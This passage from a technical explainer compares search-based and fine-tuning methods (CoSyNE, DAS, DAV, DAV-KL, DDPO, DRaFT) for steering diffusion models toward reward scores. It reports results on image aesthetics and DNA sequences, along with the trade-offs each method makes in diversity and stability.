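The two approaches also work together. Jajal and colleagues ran CoSyNE on Diffusion-DPO, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on pairs of images in which people had marked the better one. These searches had 15 steps and used ImageReward on the Open Image Preferences prompts:

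| Model | Best-of-N | CoSyNE |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.71 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 1.54 | 1.74 |

Fine-tuning added 0.03 to CoSyNE's best score, which is small compared with the standard deviation of more than 0.2 between prompts. Search added 0.20 to the fine-tuned model's best-of-N score, so a fine-tuned model can still benefit from search. These results don't show that search is generally more powerful than fine-tuning, because CoSyNE optimised ImageReward directly and Diffusion-DPO's training did not use it.

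### DAV and training on searched samples

Lee and colleagues combine the approaches more closely in a method called DAV, which repeats two stages:

1. Search with the current model. At each denoising step, draw several candidates, shifted along the reward's gradient if it has one, and keep one at random, favouring those with higher predicted rewards.
2. Train the model to make the resulting denoising paths more likely.

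The second stage minimises the forward KL, which heavily penalises the model for dropping a kind of image that the search found. But the model can't recover kinds that the search missed, and each new search starts from the updated model. If training copied an exact search perfectly, k rounds would multiply the weight of an output with reward r by exp(kr/α). Lee and colleagues set α to 0.005 for the aesthetic score. At that setting, a reward lead of 0.01 for left-hand dogs would turn even odds into 7.4 to 1 after one round and 55 to 1 after two. DAV reduces this effect by giving the reward little influence over early steps, when the layout forms. A variant, DAV-KL, also penalises distance from the original model.

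They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic score as the reward. DAS, the tempered particle method described earlier, searches without training:

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Visual distance (LPIPS) | Training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | none |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 72 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 2 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 82 |
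| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 99 |
| DAS, no training | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 | none |
| DAV followed by another search | 9.18 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 82 |

DAV reached a higher reward than DDPO and DRaFT while keeping more diversity and a much better ImageReward score. But it lost some of the original model's diversity, whereas DAS lost none on this measure. DAS also beat DAV-KL on both reward and diversity, so for a few prompts it would be better to search the original model than to train on searched samples. Searching again with the DAV model raised the reward further without reducing diversity any more.

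The repeated rounds were essential. The aesthetic score did not improve when Lee and colleagues kept drawing training samples from searches with the original model. In an experiment on DNA sequences, DAV again kept part of the diversity. The average number of edits separating two sequences fell from 112 to 88 under DAV and to 49 under DDPO, although predicted activity was similar for the two methods.

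Training a model on samples found by search can also make it repeat the search's mistakes. In the DNA experiment, the search relied on one-step predictions, which are unreliable early in denoising. Lee and colleagues warn that training on those early steps could make the model reproduce the errors and become unstable, so they excluded the first 80 of the 128 steps from training. In the image experiments, too many training updates on each batch of searched samples reduced diversity and agreement with the prompt.

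The model also learns flaws that the reward doesn't penalise. When the reward favoured small file sizes, DAV-KL learned to keep only the core parts of the animals. A program could screen searched samples with a held-out metric before training on them, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat an error found in a few images.
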